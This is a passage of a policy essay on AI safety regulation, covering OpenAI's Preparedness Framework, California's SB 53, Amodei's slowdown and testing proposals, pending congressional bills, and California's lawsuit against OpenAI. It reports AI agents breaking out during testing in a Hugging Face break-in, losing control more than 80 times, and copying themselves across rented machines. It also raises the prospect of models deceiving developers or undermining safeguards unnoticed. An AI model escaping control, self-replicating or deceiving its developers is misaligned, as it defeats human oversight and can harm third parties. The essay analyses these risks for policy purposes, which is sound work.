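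Those criteria show how a threat model can determine in advance which risks qualify. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $100 billion figure that Halstead and Righetti mention is therefore a low reading of that threshold. A replicator that nobody could remove would easily meet the requirement that harm be impossible to remedy. But it would take more than 130 botnets like the one in the example to cause $200 billion of damage, so that botnet would not be severe enough.

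OpenAI says it set the high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address smaller harms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, welcomed the research categories but raised the worry that models might undermine safeguards without anyone noticing.

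OpenAI's downgrade of self-replication was easier to defend in April 2025 than it is now. That month, the AI Security Institute found no credible threat of self-replication from the models it tested. Since then, models have copied themselves across rented machines in several countries, which makes replication much more plausible and measurable. Nothing comparable has changed the estimate of its severity. OpenAI can also argue that an agent has to hack in order to spread widely, and that it still tracks hacking. This is a good argument about agents that break into machines, but it doesn't cover agents that rent their own, as in METR's scenario.

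eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the legal definitions separate from their own. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the new laws in mind, covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which is close to California's wording. Each company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 even if its main policy had no threshold that a botnet of any likely size would reach.

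### Slowing down, testing and licensing

Amodei's plan to slow AI development stems from the fear of a single irreversible event. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* describes its three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic says it is already arranging, with desks, badges and laptops. The US government might waive antitrust rules so that companies could agree on safety standards. The United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments so that Chinese companies didn't speed up while American ones held back. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

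To someone who mainly expects criminal botnets, this looks like misplaced effort, because alignment research doesn't restrain criminals and the open-weight models they would use have already been released. The best reply is that delaying frontier models also delays the open models that follow them, and that defenders need the time too. The Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full in roughly a year.

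The antitrust waiver raises a different problem, because competition law exists to prevent agreements between the largest companies to hold back. A new entrant might suspect that the slowdown was meant to benefit the incumbents. Amodei would leave the decision to the government, which could limit a waiver to safety standards. But officials would need to understand the technology well enough to tell a safety standard from a barrier to entry.

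Earlier in 2026, alongside a policy essay by Amodei, Anthropic published a legislative proposal modelled on aviation regulation. Independent testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei explains that Anthropic backed transparency laws such as SB 53 first because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have missed the real ones.

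Testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents got out during testing. The proposal's provisions on security standards and incident reports address that problem more directly. Testing is also poorly suited to persistent harm, since a criminal can improve a released model by building better software around it, the method the Toronto team used. However, a test of how well a model can spread once someone has removed its safeguards would be useful against both kinds of harm.

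By early December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating the strongest models, none of which had become law, according to Transformer. All three would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models and would leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

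The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is the part most relevant to persistent harm, because a small victim such as RubyGems could use it as easily as a large one. The draft's weakness, on Amodei's own view of the risk, is that it would take effect slowly. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it on the first day of 2027, they would begin in July 2028, well after the period in which Amodei thinks a swarm might be able to take over the internet.

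Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their bill would ban superintelligent AI, along with systems that have certain traits thought to lead to it. The magazine Reason objects that the ban would criminalize some of today's AI. Supporters can reply that a rule that applies only once superintelligence exists would come too late to enforce. That reply is strong if the danger is one irreversible event, but much weaker if it is a long series of recoverable ones.

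### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability applies after harm occurs and has no $1 billion threshold. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents. Bonta's office calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims this created a public nuisance and broke the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

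Those laws are old and general, so the state could act on an incident that cost little and hurt nobody. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company has made public.

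OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. This matters for fairness, but it is a weak defence if the practice was negligent everywhere. A stronger objection is that the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Companies may publish fewer incidents if they learn that doing so can lead to lawsuits, and outsiders already find only some of the cases.

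The answer is to make reporting compulsory and protect the reports. Under the EU's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California keeps such reports out of public records, but officials can pass them to the attorney general. For an incident that causes neither injury nor catastrophic loss, SB 53 requires a report only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state may therefore depend on voluntary disclosure for many incidents like those in the lawsuit. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, so voluntary disclosure may not have been working well.

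A lawsuit would be difficult in the botnet example. Few people would hire a lawyer over $1,500, so victims would have to sue as a group or rely on a state to sue for them. Whoever sued would have to show which model the agent ran on and that its developer had been careless. If a criminal had downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards, a court might well blame only the criminal.

Victims of a catastrophe would easily notice the harm, but no company could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or for mass death. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one costs it nothing extra, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful. This is one of the better arguments for testing models in advance. For damage between those extremes, such as a wiped database or a week of disruption, liability probably works quite well.

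### Everyday harm and small developers

Critics argue that catastrophe rules draw attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. The botnet example lends this some support, since a loss of $1.5 billion could fall outside the main American laws on frontier AI. There are signs of the same problem in company policy. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it removed manipulation by models from the risks the framework covers, and it now handles that risk through its rules for model behaviour and limits on political uses.

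The best defense of writing frontier laws narrowly is that other laws already cover everyday harm. Theft is a crime whoever commits it, and at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbots, according to the Associated Press. Few older laws require anyone to prepare for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Narrow laws may also have been easier to pass. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader California bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. But existing laws only partly address an AI-run botnet, because ordinary criminal law requires someone to prosecute.

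The other common complaint is that safety rules favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and testers. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Companies sometimes support regulation because it burdens their rivals more, but SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold legislators had raised from $100 million to answer opponents. New York will also charge its large developers for the cost of running its scheme.

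The complaint applies more to mandatory testing than to these transparency laws. A threshold based on computing power could apply to a young company with one very large model and little income. Regulators could reduce the burden by paying for the first tests, or by letting a developer rely on tests of a similar model, as the EU's code already allows in some cases.

Exempting small developers also has a drawback, mostly for preventing persistent harm, because the models that could run on hijacked cameras and television boxes are small and many organisations can train or modify one. Extending SB 53 to all of these organisations would burden university groups and hobbyists while doing little to stop anonymous criminals. Someone who worries mainly about botnets therefore has good reason to regulate the companies that sell the devices, connect them to the internet and process the stolen payments,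 because there are far fewer of these companies and they are much easier to find.
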